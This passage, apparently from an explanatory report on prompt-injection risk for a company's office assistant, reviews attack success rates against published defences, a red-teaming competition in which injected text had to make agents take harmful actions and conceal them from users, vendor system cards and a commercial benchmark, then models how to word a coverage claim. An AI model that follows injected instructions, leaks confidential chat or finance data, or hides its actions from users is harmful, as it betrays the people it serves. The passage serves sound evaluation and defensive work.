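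With GPT-4o mini and no defence, the fixed attack succeeded in 43.3% of fully specified cases, 63.9% of those with open parameters and 87.5% of those with an open action. PIGuard's failure rate under the adaptive attack rose in the same order, from 17.3% for fully specified tasks to 54.2% for those with an open action. The rates for Progent, DRIFT and ROPE were at or below 11% in every group.

Priya could therefore reduce her risk by asking the assistant to tell Northgate the new date rather than to deal with Northgate's ticket. Relying on this would be unwise, because people use assistants partly to avoid spelling out each step. But a supplier can report test results for each kind of request, and the company can restrict the assistant's tools more tightly when a request leaves the action open.

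Ma and colleagues also cite work in which much stronger attackers, with access to the model's parameters and full knowledge of the defence, raised the attack success rate against many published defences back above 90%. Few outsiders could attack a hosted assistant that way, so this result is closer to a worst case. Even the adaptive comparison leaves out three of the families above, since none of the ten defences trains the model to rank instructions, specifically checks memory writes or relies on a person's approval.

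### Results for recent models

Dziemian and colleagues ran a competition that covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer screen. In most scenarios, an attack had to cause a harmful action and keep it out of the agent's answer to the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which failed at least once in every scenario. Agents that call tools, the type closest to Priya's assistant, were the most vulnerable, at 4.8%.

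Dziemian and colleagues call these rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. But the concealment rule lowers the rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and only about half of those also met the other criteria. If Priya's assistant leaked the internal chat to a competitor and then told her, the attack wouldn't count in most of the competition's scenarios.

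Each attack also controlled only one source, so the competition didn't test instructions split across sources, such as an email and a ticket. The models tested are now about a year old. Several came from labs that sponsored the competition and supplied co-authors, and models from two of those labs, Anthropic and OpenAI, did best. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking, so they couldn't deliberately favour one.

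Dziemian and colleagues collected 44 attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model, and these succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against the other models. Attacks that beat weak models rarely worked on strong ones, so a supplier who tests with attacks that beat an older, weaker model may overestimate its defences.

Developers publish their own results in system cards. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model on an external benchmark of indirect injection. This comparison with Anthropic's earlier models doesn't give customers an attack success rate they can use for planning. The card also reports robustness separately for coding, computer use and browser use, but none of these closely matches searching a company's mail and tickets.

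PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* comes closer to office work and includes newer models. The firm adds attacks based on real ones to long professional tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. Success rates were:

- 2.4% for Gemini 4 Carbon
- 4.3% for Gemini 4 Argon
- 7.6% for GPT-6 Astra
- 10.0% for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced on 9 November
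- 33.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol
- 91.4% for Grok 4.5.

PromptArmor works in AI security and advertises that its benchmark achieves leading success rates against the strongest models, so it benefits from alarming results. The 95% intervals for attack success are also wide, at 5.8% to 14.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 3.8% to 11.4% for GPT-6 Astra, so the results don't settle which model is safer. Judging by the width of the intervals, each model was probably run about 200 times. If that total includes five runs of each case, as the note "k=5" seems to mean, the real uncertainty is probably larger, because repeated runs of one case tend to give the same result.

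The results show how much a score depends on the test. Of Google's models, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the weakest model in the competition, while Gemini 4 Carbon came first in this test. GPT-5.6-Luna had a perfect score on the 40 original AgentDojo cases, but a third of the attacks in this test succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, a model of the same generation.

### How to word a coverage claim

A supplier who says that an assistant "blocks 98% of prompt injections" hasn't given Priya's company enough information to use. Chang and colleagues ask the developers of defences to state which categories they tested, which ones the defence should stop and which are out of scope. Developers should also say where the defence intervenes and what it needs to know, such as the source label of each passage. For Priya's assistant, a useful claim might read as follows, with invented figures:

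In November 2026 the supplier tested version 4.1 of the assistant with all seven sources connected. Testers put hostile text in outside mail and customer tickets and tried to get data from the internal chat and the finance database. The attacks used Instruction Manipulation, Structural Spoofing and Social Engineering, and each was visible, in plain English and complete in one message. Testers could revise an attack up to 50 times after seeing the result. They reached their goal in 3 of 120 cases. The assistant completed the user's task in 104 cases, compared with 110 when it ran the same tasks without an attack. The tests did not cover images, web pages, shared documents, payment references, saved notes or conditional instructions. The mail connector sends nothing without the user's approval, whatever the model does.

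The claim lists the sources because the company has to compare them with its inventory. With memory included, the inventory has eight pairs of sources that can bring untrusted text together with confidential data, and these tests cover four of them. The other four involve web pages and saved notes, so the company could switch off web search and memory until someone tests those pairs.

The supplier could also have divided the three successes by the number of attempts instead of the number of cases. With up to 50 attempts in each of 120 cases, the rate could be as low as 3 in 6,000, or 0.05%, compared with 2.5% per case. Both figures would be accurate, but the rate per case is more useful to the company because an attacker who succeeds only on the 50th attempt still gets the data.

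The last sentence of the claim describes a limit outside the model, so the company can check it separately by trying to send mail without approval. The test results apply only to the version and connectors the supplier tested. If the supplier changes the model or a connector gains a write action, the company should ask for new results.
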